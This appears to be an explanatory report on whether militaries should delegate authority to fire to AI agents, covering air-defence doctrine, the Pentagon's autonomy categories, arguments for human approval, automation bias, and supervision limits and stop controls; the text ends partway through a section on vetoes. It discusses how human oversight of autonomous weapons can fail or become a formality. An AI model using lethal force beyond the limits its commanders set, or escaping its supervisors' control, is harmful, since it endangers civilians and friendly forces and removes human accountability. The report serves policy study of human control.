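# Delegating Authority to Fire to AI Agents in Military Command: Speed, Automation Bias and Compressed Decisions

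## How a decision to fire is made, and where an AI agent could enter it

Engagement authority is the right to order fire on a target. A named commander holds it and can delegate parts of it down the chain of command, usually with conditions. Armed forces are now considering whether to delegate some of it to AI agents. An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal through several steps and uses other tools without a person directing each step. The main argument for delegating to agents is speed, because a swarm of drones can arrive faster than people can assess each one.

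There are three broad positions on delegating the decision to fire. Some people hold that a person must approve every strike. Others would let a machine fire in defence while a person supervises it and can stop it. A third group would let an agent act on permission that a commander gave before the attack began, and some versions of that permission include striking back at the attacker. In military practice, "the decision to fire" is several decisions, although people on all sides speak of it as one, and an agent could take over some of them without the others.

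### From first detection to the result

Suppose thirty small drones fly low from two directions towards an American air base overseas. The kill chain is the series of steps from detecting the drones to striking them and assessing the result. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff describe each step in the 2017 edition of *Countering Air and Missile Threats*, the American doctrine on air defence.

Traditional early-warning systems have difficulty detecting small aircraft that fly low and slowly. A sensor reading is only a detection until a computer or an operator evaluates it and turns it into a track, a digital record of one object that units can share.

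The defenders must then identify each track. Positive identification relies on direct evidence, such as a coded transponder reply, a visual sighting or a radar contact that matches an authenticated voice report. Procedural identification relies on behaviour. An aircraft that keeps to the assigned routes, heights and times counts as friendly, and one that does not may count as hostile. Small drones are harder to identify positively because they look like those that friendly forces fly. One shortcut is to identify a single aircraft and give the same label to everything flying in formation with it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this "guilt by association" and warn that it raises the risk of shooting friendly aircraft and of not shooting hostile ones. With thirty tracks closing on the base, the shortcut is still attractive. The Joint Chiefs accept that a commander facing many simultaneous attacks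 may have to tolerate weaker identification, and more danger to friendly aircraft, so that fewer attackers get through.

The next step is to choose a weapon. Jammers, guns, missiles and interceptor drones differ in range, cost and danger to anything else in the air. An officer with commit authority can order a battery to track and target a drone, which prepares the shot but does not permit it. The officer who holds engagement authority must give that permission separately. Three standard orders then control the firing. "Engage" is the order to fire. "Cease engagement" stops the firing sequence but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is the emergency order to stop firing and, if the equipment allows, to stop missiles in flight too.

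Last, the defenders assess whether the drone fell. If time allows, they can fire, check the result and fire again only if they need to. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend this practice for defending against ballistic missiles because it saves interceptors. If a drone survives, the defenders return to an earlier step.

### Delegation before AI

Engagement authority for a whole theatre starts with the joint force commander, the officer in charge of the US forces there. That officer normally delegates it to an area air defence commander, who may pass it down to regional or sector commanders and finally to the crew of a single battery. How far down it is delegated depends on the target. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's example, the lowest-level short-range units may decide to fire on drones and cruise missiles, while the decision to fire on an enemy aircraft normally stays with a sector commander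 or someone higher. A senior commander may also keep the authority "to prevent inadvertent escalation by a lower-level command". The people facing the thirty drones would therefore probably be fairly junior and already hold the authority to fire.

The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a non-binding advisory, works through a case much like this one. An airspace order authorises the base commander to use the base's own defences within a set zone around the base, and the commander runs the defence from an operations centre there. Inside the United States, the commander would also have to coordinate with local, state and federal agencies, which can delay the kill chain unless the parties settle matters beforehand. Some of the delay from human control comes from this kind of coordination, and a faster machine at the console would not reduce it.

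Whoever holds the authority to fire must use it within the rules of engagement, a military's orders on when, how and against whom its members may use force. These rules can forbid firing across an international boundary or at targets beyond visual range. They never remove a unit commander's right and duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Even in self-defense, the response should be proportional, and the unit should try to calm the situation if time permits.

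Within those rules, air-defence commanders use three control orders, each for a particular area and time:

- Weapons hold: units fire only in self-defence or on the order of a higher authority.
- Weapons tight, the normal status: units fire only on targets they have identified as hostile.
- Weapons free: units may fire on anything they have not positively identified as friendly.

A crew may shoot down an unidentified drone under weapons free, but under weapons tight it may do so only in self-defence. A commander who declares weapons free over a base makes a judgement about a class of objects, in one volume of airspace and for a limited time, without having looked at any particular drone. The crews then decide whether to fire on each one. Armed forces delegated fire decisions in this way long before AI, including some to machines. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that certain surface-to-air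 systems can detect and engage targets automatically when there are many of them.

A headquarters can also supervise its batteries more or less closely. Under centralised control, a battery must ask permission for each track. Under decentralised control, the usual mode, the headquarters monitors and steps in only by exception. A battery that loses all contact goes over to autonomous operation, in which its commander takes full responsibility and works from the rules and orders already received. "Autonomous" here describes people who have lost contact with their superiors, which often causes confusion. Each arrangement has a counterpart in the debate about machines, but the subordinate in the doctrine is a trained officer, who may notice something the order did not foresee.

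### Four acts that a commander could hand over

At the air base, an agent could take over any of four acts, one of which is declaring a track hostile. US commanders normally delegate this to the tactical level, and Patriot batteries and ships with the Aegis combat system can already do it automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say automatic identification reduces work and gives quicker results in a crowded sky, but they list friendly fire, attacks on civilians and accidental protection of the enemy among its dangers. Under weapons tight, a crew may fire at any track declared hostile, so a commander who lets software make that declaration has handed over much of the decision to fire, even if a person still gives the order.

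Another act is assigning a weapon to the track. A poor choice can waste a scarce missile on a cheap drone or send it through airspace where friendly aircraft are flying. The third act is permitting fire on the incoming drone. American doctrine treats this decision as separate from the preparations, even when one unit holds both commit and engagement authority.

The fourth is ordering a counterattack on whoever or whatever launched the drones, which differs in kind from the other three. To shoot down a drone, the defenders need to know where it is and that it is hostile, but to strike back they need to know who sent it, and the flight path may mislead them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts how Ukraine used quadcopter drones to hit airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. Quadcopters have a short range, so a Russian commander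 who traced them back would have found a launch site on Russian soil.

The target is different too. A drone carries nobody, but a launch site may have a crew, and civilians may live next to it. Defenders can also kill people, however, if they mistake an airliner for an attacker. A launch site may also be in another country, and a strike on it could draw that country into the fighting or, if it is already involved, give it a reason to escalate.

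American doctrine already treats strikes on launchers as a separate offensive mission, with its own planning and target selection. Forces need specific authorisation to cross a national border, and this restriction can apply even to defensive missiles. Higher authorities can grant permission to cross in advance, after hostilities begin or under stated conditions. This is a partial precedent for authorising a counterattack in advance, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe permission granted to the joint force commander, who is several levels above a battery crew.

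Speed still has some value in a counterattack, because mobile launchers drive away or fire again, and US planners would rather destroy missiles and drones before launch than after it. For the defence, however, the decision must come before the approaching drone arrives. A commander who takes an hour to decide on a counterattack may lose the chance to hit the launcher, but the interception does not depend on that decision.

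### How closely a person is involved

A person can be involved in any of these acts in one of three ways. With a human in the loop, the machine fires only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine fires unless a supervising person stops it. Under advance authority, a commander authorizes a machine before the attack to act without further approval if stated conditions hold.

The Pentagon sorts weapons in a similar way but uses its own terms. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. The current definitions are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive that the White House ordered the Pentagon to review in 2026. An autonomous weapon system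 can, once activated, select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. Operator-supervised systems are a subset designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

| Level of involvement | What a person does about the thirty drones | Nearest Pentagon category |
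|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approves fire on each drone, or on one defined group, before anything fires | Semi-autonomous |
| Human-on-the-loop | Watches while the machine fires, and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Advance authority | Sets conditions before the attack and approves nothing afterwards | Autonomous |

The first two matches are approximate, as Just Security notes, and the third is even looser. Advance authority is a kind of permission, while the Pentagon's categories describe weapons. A supervised machine also acts on permission given earlier, so in practice the second and third rows differ in whether someone is watching the machine and can stop it.

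The phrase "specific target group" matters for swarms because it lets an officer select many targets with one approval. The Department of Defense uses it to mean a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, and not a general class or type. An officer who approves fire on a particular swarm of thirty drones has therefore selected the targets, and the weapon stays semi-autonomous, which would not be true if the officer had approved fire on every drone of that model. It is less clear whether an approval still covers every target after the group scatters. Just Security describes an officer who sends weapons against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance found twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the weapons arrive. A drone swarm that splits up around a base, perhaps among friendly drones, poses the same problem within seconds.

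The hardware also does not determine whether a person is in the loop or on it. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, as having an "operator on the loop". But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final call on each target, which puts the person in the loop. A force could change that by changing its procedures, without modifying the drone.

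### What an agent adds to older automation

Automation in this field is decades old. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and attack radar emitters from the early 1990s, and automatic identification on ships and missile batteries is also well established. These systems apply rules that people wrote beforehand. The identification matrix in the American doctrine is a logic tree. If a track is not friendly, its position, the rules of engagement and the control order in force determine what happens next. People can read such a tree and test its branches one by one, but a system that uses it cannot act on an instruction that nobody has turned into a rule.

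The European aerospace company Airbus is developing a framework for military AI agents. A commander would enter a task in ordinary language, and the software would work out which specialised agents the task needs and run them together across several systems. Airbus has defined about 90 agents so far, including one that picks out relevant imagery and sensor data and one that triggers a drone or satellite to gather more. This is a manufacturer's account of its own product, and it concerns information and recommendations rather than firing. Airbus also wants the framework to address hallucination, in which a model produces false output, and the difficulty of tracing how an agent reached its result.

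At the air base, the commander might order the defenders to protect the fuel store first, save the missiles for anything larger than a small drone, and keep clear of a medical helicopter due at dawn. A rule-based system cannot use this order until someone converts it into settings. An agent could interpret the order, look up the helicopter's route, use an acoustic sensor to check a doubtful radar track, and match each drone to a jammer or a gun. It could then request permission from the duty officer or, if the commander had allowed it, send an order directly to the battery. The agent would fill gaps in the commander's order with its own interpretation of what the commander meant, and testers cannot list those interpretations in advance as they can list the branches of a decision tree.

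David Petraeus, the retired US general and former CIA director, gave a similar example at a summit held by the broadcaster NDTV in New Delhi on 23 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Sees AI Agents Combining Sensors for Air Defense* (2026) reports that he described several agents assisting a commander at once, and AI that combines radar and acoustic readings into one air-defence picture. NDTV reported that he also described an agent selecting an interceptor for an incoming drone. "The human is not in the loop anymore," he said. "The human is on the loop."

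Petraeus's example was hypothetical. He announced no deployment or timetable, and NDTV reported that he called present experiments with autonomous systems early. He had predicted the same move from in the loop to on the loop in July 2025, in the Aspen Security Forum session *Power, Security, and Influence in the AI Era*. TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026) reports that he expects the beginning of "autonomous systems of autonomous systems" within four years. In his example, an agent assigns the weapon and, with a person only on the loop, in effect permits the shot. The merged sensor picture informs the judgement that a track is hostile. The example covers defence with an interceptor against a drone, not a counterattack.

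It is unclear which of the Pentagon's categories would cover such an agent. Just Security points out that the definitions focus on the weapon, while the agent may work in the command software around it. The directive's 2023 text dropped the word "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, but it defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". If an agent proposes targets and an officer selects them, the weapon remains semi-autonomous. If the agent selects the targets and the battery fires on them, no operator has selected them, and on a plain reading the agent and battery together are an autonomous weapon system, even if officers are present.

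An agent that only proposes can still affect the result. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the US National Defense University, argue that software which ranks and filters information narrows a person's choice before the person makes it. They also argue that people question a tool less as it proves fast and consistent, though they offer no measurements. An officer can trust an agent too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag. At the base, it could lead an officer to approve fire on a friendly drone that the agent had mislabelled. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice although it is right, or more reliable than the alternative. It could lead the same officer to let an attacker through while rechecking a correct label.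 Experimenters have tried to measure how prone people are to each mistake.

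## The case for a person approving every strike

The strictest position on delegation is that no weapon should fire until a person approves it. JD Vance, the US vice president, defended a version of this position at the Air Force Academy's graduation in May 2026. PBS NewsHour's *Vance delivers U.S. Air Force Academy commencement address* (2026) quotes him as saying "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines". He asked the new officers to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision makers, according to Air Force Times. Defense Daily's *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says* reports that he wanted military personnel to keep the final say when AI helps choose targets.

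Vance spoke of life and death, which leaves open whether a person must also approve a shot at an uncrewed drone. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, does not discuss interceptions separately either. It calls for designers to treat the human role as "a core design principle" and to build systems that people can oversee, audit and interrupt. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, wants Congress to make a person's decision the legal default for lethal fire, but would exempt defensive systems that must act without delay.

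The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, shares many of these groups' reasons but asks for something different. Its paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that machines already fire on missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians and often under human supervision. The ICRC does not ask for a person to approve each of those shots. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict or explain. Other autonomous weapons would face limits on their targets, area, duration and number of strikes, and a person would have to be able to step in. In August an ICRC expert stressed that the organisation was not seeking to prohibit all autonomous weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026). States have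 discussed the subject since 2014 under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In November the ICRC (2026) said it regretted that a review conference of the treaty had failed to agree to start negotiations.

Requiring a person to approve every strike is therefore easiest to defend when the strikes may kill people. Whether the requirement should also cover interceptions depends on which reasons for it one accepts.

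### The reasons for approval

One argument concerns context. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. It also forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Whether a strike meets these rules depends on facts that can change within seconds, and on weighing civilian harm against military advantage.
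2. Nobody can reduce that judgement to a formula for a machine to apply.
3. A commander who gives permission in advance does not know exactly what the machine will strike, or when and where.
4. Therefore a person must judge each strike shortly before it happens.

The ICRC gives examples of how hard it can be to judge whether a person may lawfully be attacked. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle and raising his hands may look much like one about to shoulder it and fire. Some states read a white flag as surrender and others as a wish to talk. A civilian who steals weapons from a base may be a lawful target if the theft is meant to help the enemy, but not if it is for personal gain.

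The ICRC, however, allows a commander to make the legal judgement when switching the weapon on, rather than before each strike, provided that strict limits leave few possible outcomes and the commander can assess all of them. A gun that defends a warship against missiles on the open sea could meet those conditions. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a weapon that targets people could meet them.

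Progress in AI is most likely to weaken the second premise. The ICRC's examples concern weapons that match sensor readings to a general target profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. An agent built on a language model could also read intelligence reports, compare old and new images and explain its conclusion, and such agents may come to judge some of these cases better than a tired soldier does. The ICRC also argues that existing rules place the duty to judge an attack on people, and that a user who cannot understand or predict a weapon's behaviour is in effect firing blind. Neither argument depends on the machine's skill at any one task. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) also rejects the promise that new weapons will be more humane, because today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought widespread devastation. That is a fair reason to be wary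 of such promises, but it does not compare a machine's judgement with a person's in the same situation.

Another argument for human approval is that some strikes will meet every condition the commander wrote down and still be wrong for a reason nobody foresaw. A person who must approve the strike may notice the reason and refuse, while a machine with advance authority fires once its conditions are met. An officer writing about AI targeting for The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, ends by reminding commanders, "You can say no." But people sometimes obey bad orders, and developers can train an agent to decline some. A defender of approval could reply that a single software update can remove an agent's refusals from every copy at once, whereas a government that wants officers to obey has to win over or replace many of them.

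Requiring a person to approve each shot also slows an automated error that could otherwise repeat at machine speed. Annett and Giordano, in the second part of their essay, argue that friction in command used to force people to pause and reflect, and that AI removes much of it. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, call the person in this role a "fail-safe actor", who catches failures the system would not correct itself.

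Human approval is a useful fail-safe only if the person catches the machine's errors, and some evidence suggests that people and machines make different errors. ARI recounts that when researchers stuck pieces of tape on a stop sign, an image-recognition system classified it as a speed limit sign with high confidence, a mistake few drivers would make. ARI also describes an early failure of Maven, the Pentagon's software for finding objects in images. Its training data came from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it was of little use for tracking refugees moving through Ukraine until its developers added satellite images from there. People noticed that problem while doing analysis, but an officer with a few seconds to approve a shot might not.

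The last argument is moral. Killing someone is a moral decision, and only a being that can understand what killing means and answer for it can make that decision. Software can do neither, so a person must decide. Vance took this view when he endorsed Pope Leo XIV's warning against handing the most important moral decisions to digital technology. Air Force Times (2026) reports that he credited service members with ensuring that lethality coexists with "heart and conscience". Amoroso and colleagues likewise hold that the human role includes acting as a moral agent and being someone others can hold accountable.

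Unlike the others, this argument does not depend on how accurate the machine is, so experiments cannot settle it. Its weak point is the step from "a person must decide" to "a person must decide on each strike". An officer who orders artillery fire on a trench has made a moral decision without knowing who is in it, and a commander who sets conditions for a machine could claim the same. Defenders of the argument must hold that somebody should consider the particular people who are about to die, not just the category of target. Many accepted ways of fighting already do not meet that standard.

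### Drones and people

The arguments don't apply equally to both decisions at the air base from the previous section, where thirty small drones are approaching and the defenders may also want to strike the launch site.

| Reason for approval | Shooting down an uncrewed drone | A strike that may kill people |
|---|---|---|
| Judging context | Weak over empty ground, stronger if the track could be a crewed aircraft or wreckage could fall on homes | Strong |
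| Ability to refuse | Useful when the identification is doubtful | Strong |
| Slowing a mistaken sequence | Can stop a run of wrong shots, but can also let a drone through | Strong if the strike can wait |
| Need for a moral agent | Applies only if the shot endangers people | Applies fully |

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) instead proposes restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. These stay military from when a commander switches the weapon on until it strikes, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry civilians by the afternoon. The chair of the UN expert group had included this restriction in earlier versions of a negotiating text, but the group's draft report of July 2026, which lists elements for a possible future treaty, left it out.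 The ICRC also proposed banning weapons triggered by a person's presence.

Tanks and warships have crews, so the ICRC's rule would still let a machine fire at an object with people inside. Anyone who accepts the moral argument in full would have to reject that. The rule also may not let a machine fire at every launch site. A purpose-built launcher is military by nature, but an ordinary truck from which a crew flies small drones is harder to classify. The ICRC uses repurposed utility trucks as an example of a bad target for an autonomous weapon, because fleeing civilians drive similar ones.

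### How approval could work

The article on The Cove opens with an imagined strike. At 02:47 an allied force's software recommends a target to an Australian commander, with a stated confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, including thirty for the legal officer. Intelligence staff whom the commander has never met spent sixteen hours studying the target. The commander asks whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies, checks the recommendation with the allied staff, and authorises the strike. The strike goes well, but the commander thinks about it for six months because no written procedure covered any of this. The article proposes five procedures that a unit could adapt, which are a good starting point for describing what approval should involve.

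The Cove describes a call-and-response procedure in which the operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and the origin of its training data, and the commander acknowledges each item aloud. The origin matters because a score of 0.94 means little if the model was trained on a different kind of terrain. A separate "bias flag" marks recommendations whose training data came from a partner or an unknown source, or whose model has recently changed. A flagged strike can still go ahead, but it requires fuller documentation and may trigger a review.

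The approver also needs to know what information is missing. Amoroso and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people judge from the information in front of them and neglect what is missing, and add that people tend to stay close to the first option they see. A screen that shows one target and one score therefore encourages approval. A better screen would show, for instance, that nobody has checked the site for civilians since the previous evening, and would offer alternatives such as waiting or using a smaller weapon. There is also a legal reason to show alternatives, because attackers who can choose between targets of similar military value must pick the one likely to endanger civilians least.

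The Cove lists five questions for the legal officer to ask. The first four are whether evidence independent of the AI shows the target is lawful, whether the expected harm is proportionate, where the data came from, and whether Australian rules permit the strike, whatever the ally's rules allow. The last is "If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask before authorisation?" It is probably the most useful, because to answer it the commander has to identify what the evidence lacks while there is still time to refuse.

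Against a swarm, an officer could approve fire on a group of targets at once, within limits like those the ICRC has proposed on area, duration and number of strikes. For example, the approval might cover thirty listed tracks, inside the defended zone, for the next two minutes. A track that appeared later, or that left the group and flew towards friendly aircraft, would need a new approval.

More than one person should have to approve a counterattack. The Cove's "second pair of eyes" rule requires another authority to agree when the likely civilian harm passes a set threshold or when the recommendation comes from a partner. The unit would decide in advance who that authority is and how much delay to accept. Annett and Giordano similarly propose mandatory human checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds across the whole command system. A strike on a launch site in another country would be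 an obvious threshold.

A human-in-the-loop weapon, by definition, fires only if a person approves, so it must not fire if time runs out without a decision. A badly written rule can reverse this default. ARI proposes that the law guarantee a person at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement, though commanders could waive the delay if the mission required it and they notified Congress. ARI intends this to make human approval the norm, but it does not specify what happens if the person does not respond within five seconds. If the weapon then fires, the person has only a veto, which makes the arrangement human-on-the-loop.

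Finally, the unit should keep a record of each decision. The Cove's version lists the model, its confidence, the evidence that people checked and any flag on the data, and the results go to higher headquarters to improve doctrine. Annett and Giordano also want decision logs that others can audit. Adding a sentence on why the approver agreed would help a reviewer see whether the approver had weighed the decision or agreed out of habit.

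The Cove presents its procedures as drafts for units to try on exercise. Completing them all in ninety seconds would be difficult, and doing so against a drone twenty seconds away would be impossible. The Cove allows a shorter form of the call-and-response, in which the commander signs a checklist of the same four items.

### When approval is only a formality

A person can click "approve" without controlling anything. The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate more than a decade ago, when the British campaign group Article 36 used it to distinguish such control from perfunctory control. Amoroso and colleagues apply it to decision-support systems, arguing that the person must be able to check whether the system has perceived the situation correctly, judge its advice carefully, foresee the likely effects and reject the advice. Annett and Giordano set a looser standard, since they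 also count control that people exercise earlier, through the system's design. An approver needs time, information, competence and the freedom to refuse, and a serious lack of any one can turn approval into a formality.

ARI bases its five-second minimum partly on a laboratory study of how long drivers of automated cars need to understand the traffic around them. With less than about three seconds, people cannot form even a minimal picture of the traffic, and their understanding keeps improving noticeably until about seven seconds. ARI does not guarantee that five seconds is enough. But the figure fits poorly with ARI's claim that the difference between automatic and manual operation becomes meaningless at ten seconds or less.

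Fast software does not necessarily give the approver more time. In nuclear early warning, less than thirty minutes typically pass between launch and impact. Amoroso and colleagues argue that AI might detect a launch sooner, but leaders would have to spend some or all of the time gained checking that the detection was real.

Supporters of human approval also distinguish time pressure imposed by the situation from time pressure created by commanders. Defenders facing approaching drones have little choice but to act quickly. When staff review a list of buildings to bomb, the pressure may come from superiors who want them to keep up with the software. A commander can relieve this pressure by allowing more time, so the case for approval is much stronger there. The ICRC adds that an attacker cannot use a machine's speed as an excuse for skipping precautions. If a slower weapon would let a person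 step in and spare civilians, the law may require the attacker to use it.

The approver needs information from somewhere other than the agent. If the agent selects the images, writes the summary and calculates the score, an approver who reads all three is still relying on one source. A competent approver also knows where the system tends to fail, and Amoroso and colleagues want training to cover scepticism as well as how to operate the system. ARI would require makers to supply each system with a document listing the gaps in its training data, its known failures and the uses for which nobody has certified it. An approver could then recognise cases outside those limits.

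An officer's freedom to refuse a strike depends partly on how refusing could affect their career. An officer who wrongly overrides the machine will be blamed personally, while one who goes along with it can blame the machine. Amoroso and colleagues cite an investigation by the magazines +972 and Local Call, in which one anonymous source said that members of the Israeli military's targeting division felt judged by how many targets they generated. The Israeli military has disputed the same magazines' later reporting on its AI systems. In any force, rewarding officers for the number of strikes they approve discourages refusals. A force would do better to assess how well officers examined the evidence and to protect those who refuse in good faith.

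### When targets outnumber approvers

The main objection is that one officer cannot give thirty drones real consideration before they arrive. ARI quotes Paul Scharre, an American analyst of autonomous weapons, who argued that approval need not take much time in many applications because the person only authorises the target and the weapon guides itself. His argument addresses the delay per target but does not help an officer who has too many targets. Whether there are too many depends on the speed and spacing of the attack.

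Defenders of human approval can suggest adding approvers, each responsible for one sector, though they would need a shared picture to avoid firing twice at one drone and missing another. The force could also approve fire by group, which suits a swarm that stays together, but one wrong identification would then apply to the whole group. A third option is to invest in passive defence, such as hardened shelters, decoys and spreading aircraft out, so that a drone that gets through does less damage. This gives the approver no extra time, but it makes holding fire on a doubtful track less risky when the aircraft below are under concrete. Holding fire is much harder to justify when the track is over a field hospital or a block of flats.

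Several defenders of this position concede part of the objection. ARI would exempt time-critical defence altogether, and Annett and Giordano accept more autonomy, with safeguards, when time is short. These exceptions do little to weaken their case as long as they cover only interceptions, where the moral argument for human approval is weakest. Extending "time-critical" to strikes on mobile launchers would seriously undermine it, because launchers drive away within minutes but may have people in them.

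## The case for letting machines fire under supervision or on advance authority

Supporters of supervised defence would make the exception for time-critical interceptions the normal arrangement. Supporters of advance authority go further and would let an agent fire even if nobody can reach it once the fighting starts. Some of them would also let it strike back.

### Why waiting can cost lives

Taking ten seconds to approve a shot is a small delay against one drone, but an officer who has to approve shots at thirty drones in turn needs five minutes, and by then several may have hit the base. *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief on Ukraine's experience, argues that in saturation attacks, which aim to overwhelm a defence by numbers, requiring approval for every interception can lead to more military and civilian casualties than letting a supervised machine fire within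 fractions of a second. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) quotes Dan Driscoll, speaking as US Army secretary, as saying of a swarm of 1,000 drones that "a mere human brain can no longer keep up with that threat". Scale AI sells agent systems to the Pentagon, so its papers are better evidence of what advocates claim than of what the systems can do.

The case also depends on what the machine is shooting at. A wrong shot at a small drone usually costs an interceptor or a friendly drone, while an attacker that gets through may kill people on the ground. Let *p* be the probability that a track is hostile, *M* the harm if an attacker gets through, and *W* the harm of shooting down something friendly or civilian. Firing does less expected harm than holding fire when

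*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, which is the same as *p* > *W* / (*M* + *W*).

If losing a friendly drone is a tenth as bad as letting an attacker through, the defenders should fire at anything with more than about a 9% chance of being hostile. If the track could be a crewed helicopter, and shooting it down would be twenty times as bad as letting an attacker through, they should be at least 95% sure it is hostile before firing. The numbers are illustrative, and the comparison assumes that every shot hits and that interceptors are free. But it shows why the argument is strong when only small drones are in the air and weakens quickly when crewed aircraft are present too.

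Cheaper and safer weapons strengthen the argument. At the Air Force Association's conference in September 2026, Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which makes directed-energy weapons against drones, said these weapons cost little per shot, cause little collateral damage and save scarce interceptors. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Hiatt wanted airmen to trust their systems enough to use them when a threat leaves only seconds to respond. Hiatt's company sells these weapons, but his reasoning applies to any weapon that reduces the waste and damage from a mistaken shot.

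Defenders of human approval suggest adding approvers, which is difficult for an army short of people. The Cipher Brief puts Ukrainian frontline units at 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, and some at 30%. But the shortage matters less for approving strikes than for holding trenches, because approvers don't have to be at the front. Ukraine's defence minister wants drone operators to be able to work from anywhere in the country.

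### Defences that already fire by themselves

Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone is a current example. According to The Cipher Brief, its developers designed it to detect and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The article treats this as supervised autonomy but gives no hit rates and does not describe what a supervisor sees or how they would stop an interception.

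How Octopus fits Ukraine's own rules is also unclear. Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at Cambridge University, writes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that Ukraine prohibits using AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. The prohibition may not cover uncrewed targets, or crews may in practice confirm shots even though the design doesn't require it. Neither article resolves this, so Octopus is better evidence that developers are building such interceptors than that Ukraine has decided to let them fire without approval.

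Weapons that defend ships and bases have had automatic modes for much longer. Scale AI points out that Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx, a gun that warships use as a last defence against missiles, all react faster than any human chain of command could. According to The Cipher Brief, the Pentagon's directive permits operator-supervised weapons in time-critical defence, especially when a saturation attack threatens a fixed installation, vehicle or ship.

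Supporters can therefore argue that they want to extend an old practice to a new threat. The precedent is mixed, since Patriot and Aegis crews have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft. It also involves rule-based machines rather than AI agents.

### How supervision could work

A commander who lets a machine fire under supervision has to limit how much damage it can do before a person notices a mistake. Scale AI wants systems in which commanders can set objectives, define limits beforehand, trace each decision and intervene. At the air base with thirty drones approaching, the limits might look like this:

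| Limit | Example | Mistake it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Fire only inside the defended zone, and never towards the nearby village | Stray shots or wreckage landing among civilians |
| Time | Permission lapses after twenty minutes unless the commander renews it | Firing on friendly aircraft that return after the attack |
| Target type | Small uncrewed aircraft only; anything larger needs approval | Shooting down a crewed aircraft |
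| Number of shots | Two for each track and forty in all, after which the machine must ask | Repeating one error, or wasting every interceptor on decoys |

The commander should also limit the conditions in which the machine may fire. In 2020 the Pentagon's Joint AI Center tested computer vision on the cameras that guard military sites. According to Scale AI, the models spotted intruders at least as well as human operators in bright daylight and full darkness, but did much worse at dawn and dusk. The centre's instructions therefore recommended that sites halve their security staff during the day and at night, but use as many guards as they could at dawn, at dusk and in bad weather, and perhaps switch the system off at those times. An air-defence unit could test its machine in fog or among friendly drones, for example, and let it fire without approval for each shot only in conditions where it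 had performed well.

Some tracks will meet the limits and still look odd. A drone may turn back, fly more slowly than the rest, or come from the direction of a friendly launch site. The machine should alert the supervisor to these tracks and, if time allows, hold fire until the supervisor answers. It would fire automatically on the other tracks that meet the limits.

Too many alerts would bring back the original problem. Ukraine's Avengers software, which searches drone and camera footage for targets, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or more than one a minute around the clock. The Cipher Brief proposes capping the priority alerts one person receives in a given time and using software to rank alerts and remove duplicates. Designers would still have to decide what the machine does with an odd track once the supervisor has reached the cap, and it should hold fire if there might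 be people aboard.

The stop control needs more than one setting. A button that shuts everything down would leave the base undefended, so a supervisor who suspects one mistake might hesitate to press it. It would be better to let the supervisor stop fire on one track, in one sector or everywhere, and call off interceptors already in flight where the hardware allows. After a stop, the machine should return to firing only with approval until a person switches automatic fire back on.

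The hardest choice is what the machine should do when it loses contact with its supervisor. If it stops firing, an attacker can disable the defence by jamming the link. If it keeps firing, it is no longer supervised and is acting on advance authority. One compromise is to let it continue for a few minutes within tighter limits and then stop. A fixed base can avoid much of the problem by running cables from the console to the launchers and putting a second stop control at the battery. But interceptor drones still need a radio link in flight, and a moving unit cannot easily lay cable.

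### A veto that nobody has time to use

Critics object that a supervisor cannot veto a shot that takes a fraction of a second, because the interceptor hits something before a person can see the track, understand it and reach for the control. They argue that the supervisor's presence makes full delegation look like human control and provides someone to blame when the machine makes an error.

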